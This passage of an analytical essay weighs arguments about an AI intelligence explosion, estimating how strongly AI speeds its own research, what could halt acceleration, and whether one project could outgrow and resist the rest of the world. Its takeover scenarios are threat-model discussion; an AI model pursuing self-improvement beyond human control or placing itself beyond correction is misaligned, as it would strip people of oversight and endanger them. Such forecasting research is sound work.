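The history of technological jumps gives each of them some support. AI Impacts found no large jumps in the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job, as Christiano would expect. But aircraft broke the record for crossing the Atlantic by a wide margin, because their speed didn't count until they could fly the whole way. Christiano's argument is weakest where a task has a minimum requirement like this.

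Yudkowsky's example of a threshold is Fermi's reactor, which was just below criticality an hour before reaching it. The reactor shows that a small step can produce a new kind of result, but the change was not a surprise, because Fermi had used his neutron counts to predict which layer would make the reactor critical. An abrupt change can therefore be foreseeable if somebody measures the quantity that drives it.

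World output is probably not that quantity. Yudkowsky expected it to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He thought growth would stay ordinary partly because regulation slows the use of new technology. For example, researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but testing and approval take much longer. If he is right, ordinary growth doesn't mean we are safe. Christiano's forecast also allows ordinary growth now, so we can't yet tell from the lack of an economic boom which of them is right. If world output doubled in four years and no catastrophe followed, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky.

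### Measuring the loop

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure what drives change in AI research. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if nobody added more researchers or computing power. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capability would become infinite in a finite time.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given standard. Better methods have cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. Greater efficiency makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems help researchers more, and the researchers then find further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of three numbers:

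k = return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points gained from efficiency

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. In past data, each doubling of efficiency added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a value of 6.5 in the formula.

They estimate the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. At that value, researchers must double their effort each time efficiency doubles to keep progress at the same rate, since the remaining improvements are harder to find. Earlier estimates for software, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, likewise suggest that past discoveries don't make new ones easy enough for progress to keep accelerating without help from AI.

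The middle number, the increase in research effort per point of capability, is the least certain. If the other two values stay the same, k reaches 1 when each extra point increases research effort by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model in the calculation, scores 16 points higher than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no net help when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released, a fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so k is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or roughly 0.6.

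A doubling of efficiency would then lead to about 1.5 times as much research effort, but keeping up the pace takes twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction:

| Change to the calculation | Resulting k |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
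| Engineers are twice as productive, not four times | 0.3 |
| Engineers' time is a third of research cost, so only that part benefits | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

The fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate survey of technical workers by METR, a group that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and these are also people's own estimates. Faster engineers also don't make research as a whole faster by the same factor, because computing power accounts for much of the cost. But one recent estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would put k above 1 if research effort were still only tripling, but effort may now be growing faster too. Combining the tenfold growth with the adjustment for engineers' time gives a k of about 0.4.

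The figure of 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. Suppose engineers' productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The recent gain would then be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold even though the average is below it. The calculation is therefore moderate evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about its strength now.

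Other measures show that AI's role in research is growing, but are hard to convert into a value of k. Anthropic compared the research decisions of its models with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models did better about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. The company also reported that each engineer's daily output of finished code had risen about eightfold since 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much OpenAI values the tools, but not how much they contribute to its research.

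### Faster growth without a tipping point

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements quickly or take off. He thought steady growth unlikely because it would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. The formula gives the same result for a system with no outside input. Its growth slows if k is below 1, accelerates if k is above 1, and stays constant only if k is exactly 1.

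But AI developers keep adding researchers and chips. When k is below 1, the loop multiplies the growth that these additions produce by 1/(1 − k), the same formula that gives the total effect of a single event. If k stayed at 0.6, algorithmic progress would settle at about 2.5 times the pace it would have without AI's help, but only for as long as the outside inputs kept growing. Steady growth is therefore possible over a wide range of values of k, and a large acceleration wouldn't prove that AI had passed a tipping point.

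AI's own success provides some of those inputs, because better systems earn more revenue and attract more investment, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their estimate because these work more slowly. In their full model, the strengths of the loops add up, so if the research loop is at 0.6, the economic loops need to contribute only 0.4 to reach the threshold of 1. Nobody has measured their contribution well. Local opposition also limits developers, and led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

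### Why an acceleration might stop

Even if k passes 1, it may not stay above 1. Suppose that training a system involves two necessary processes, each of which uses half of the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst of progress a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can check a result with little computing power, for example when they speed up existing code, and least where a test takes a full training run.

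Computing power could be a tighter limit. OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. If experiments can't be run with much less computing power, a million AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for chips. Attempts to measure how far extra research labour can replace experiments have been inconclusive.

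There is also evidence that better algorithms have helped large systems much more than small ones. One study estimates that efficiency in the main stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by computing power, but quality adds nothing once it exceeds computing power. A project with 100 units of computing power could then reach a capability of at most 10,000, however good its algorithms became. This is a serious problem for the basement scenario, because a small project might discover excellent algorithms and be unable to benefit from them.

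An acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at optimising code and solving mathematical problems, where answers are easy to check, without improving nearly as much at running a company or a hospital. A program that improves only at improving itself would satisfy the formula but have little effect on anything else. This would be a partial answer to Yudkowsky's argument from human generality, although progress in a narrow field might produce a method that works broadly.

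Forecasts differ widely, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025 METR published a survey on the chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong records. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Such a system might still not accelerate progress if each successor were harder to build than the last.

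### The whole industry or one project

The statements that UberTool's investors would need can also be applied to AI:

| What the case must state | Self-sustaining acceleration across the industry | One small project outgrowing the world |
|---|---|---|
| Stored potential | Algorithms can still improve, but nobody knows how far | Undiscovered insights and unused computing power, neither of them measured |
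| Barrier | The limited time of skilled researchers | A missing insight that nobody can describe |
| Amplification | k of roughly 0.6, uncertain and apparently rising | No estimate; k must exceed 1 on the project's own resources |
| Why now | AI now does a growing share of research work | Rivals have similar AI systems |
| Why this actor | Not needed | An advantage that rivals can't copy in time |
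| Substitutes | Other developers would continue the work | Other developers might get there first or soon after |
| Reversibility | Governments could restrict chips and data centres, but not erase published methods | Hard to reverse if the project could already resist everyone else |
| Refutation | Better models stop adding enough research effort | No agreed early test |

The claim about the industry is nearly concrete. Researchers can see its main mechanism and have begun to measure it, but their estimate of the most important number is still little better than a guess. The claim about a small project has changed little since 2008. It requires the same feedback, and also that the project manage without the chips, data and discoveries of a much larger world. Hanson's argument against this claim is stronger than the case for it.

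He won a narrower point than it seems, because the leading developers are no longer small. A large company with its own data centres could do much more of the relevant work in-house than Engelbart could. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a modest difference in skill between such companies could become a large difference in power during an acceleration.

Leaks might not prevent this. Suppose a rival copies everything the leader does, with a three-month delay. If both double their capability every year, the leader stays about 19 per cent ahead. Now suppose instead that progress accelerates so sharply that the leader's capability is proportional to 1/(24 − t), where t is the time in months, and the rival follows the same curve three months later.

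| Months from the start | Leader's capability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 times |
| 12 | 1.25 times |
| 21 | 2 times |
| 23 | 4 times |

No real system could follow this curve to its end, but it shows that Hanson's argument requires information to leak faster as progress speeds up. Otherwise, the same delay will leave rivals further and further behind. A limit on computing power would narrow the gap, because the leader would slow down and its rivals would catch up.

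Whether one company pulls ahead therefore depends partly on whether the whole field accelerates. The evidence for a strong feedback loop in AI research is currently better than the evidence that any company could keep the benefits to itself, but neither proves a tipping point.

Developers could get better evidence at modest cost by running randomised trials. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on the capability index. Anthropic could have randomly assigned similar research teams to use one model or the other and compared their progress. By the estimate above, a gain of 15 per cent would have indicated that the loop was strong enough to sustain itself, while a gain of 3 per cent would have counted against it. A single trial would be noisy, but repeating it with each new model would show whether k was approaching 1, just as Fermi's measurements did when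 each layer was added to the pile.
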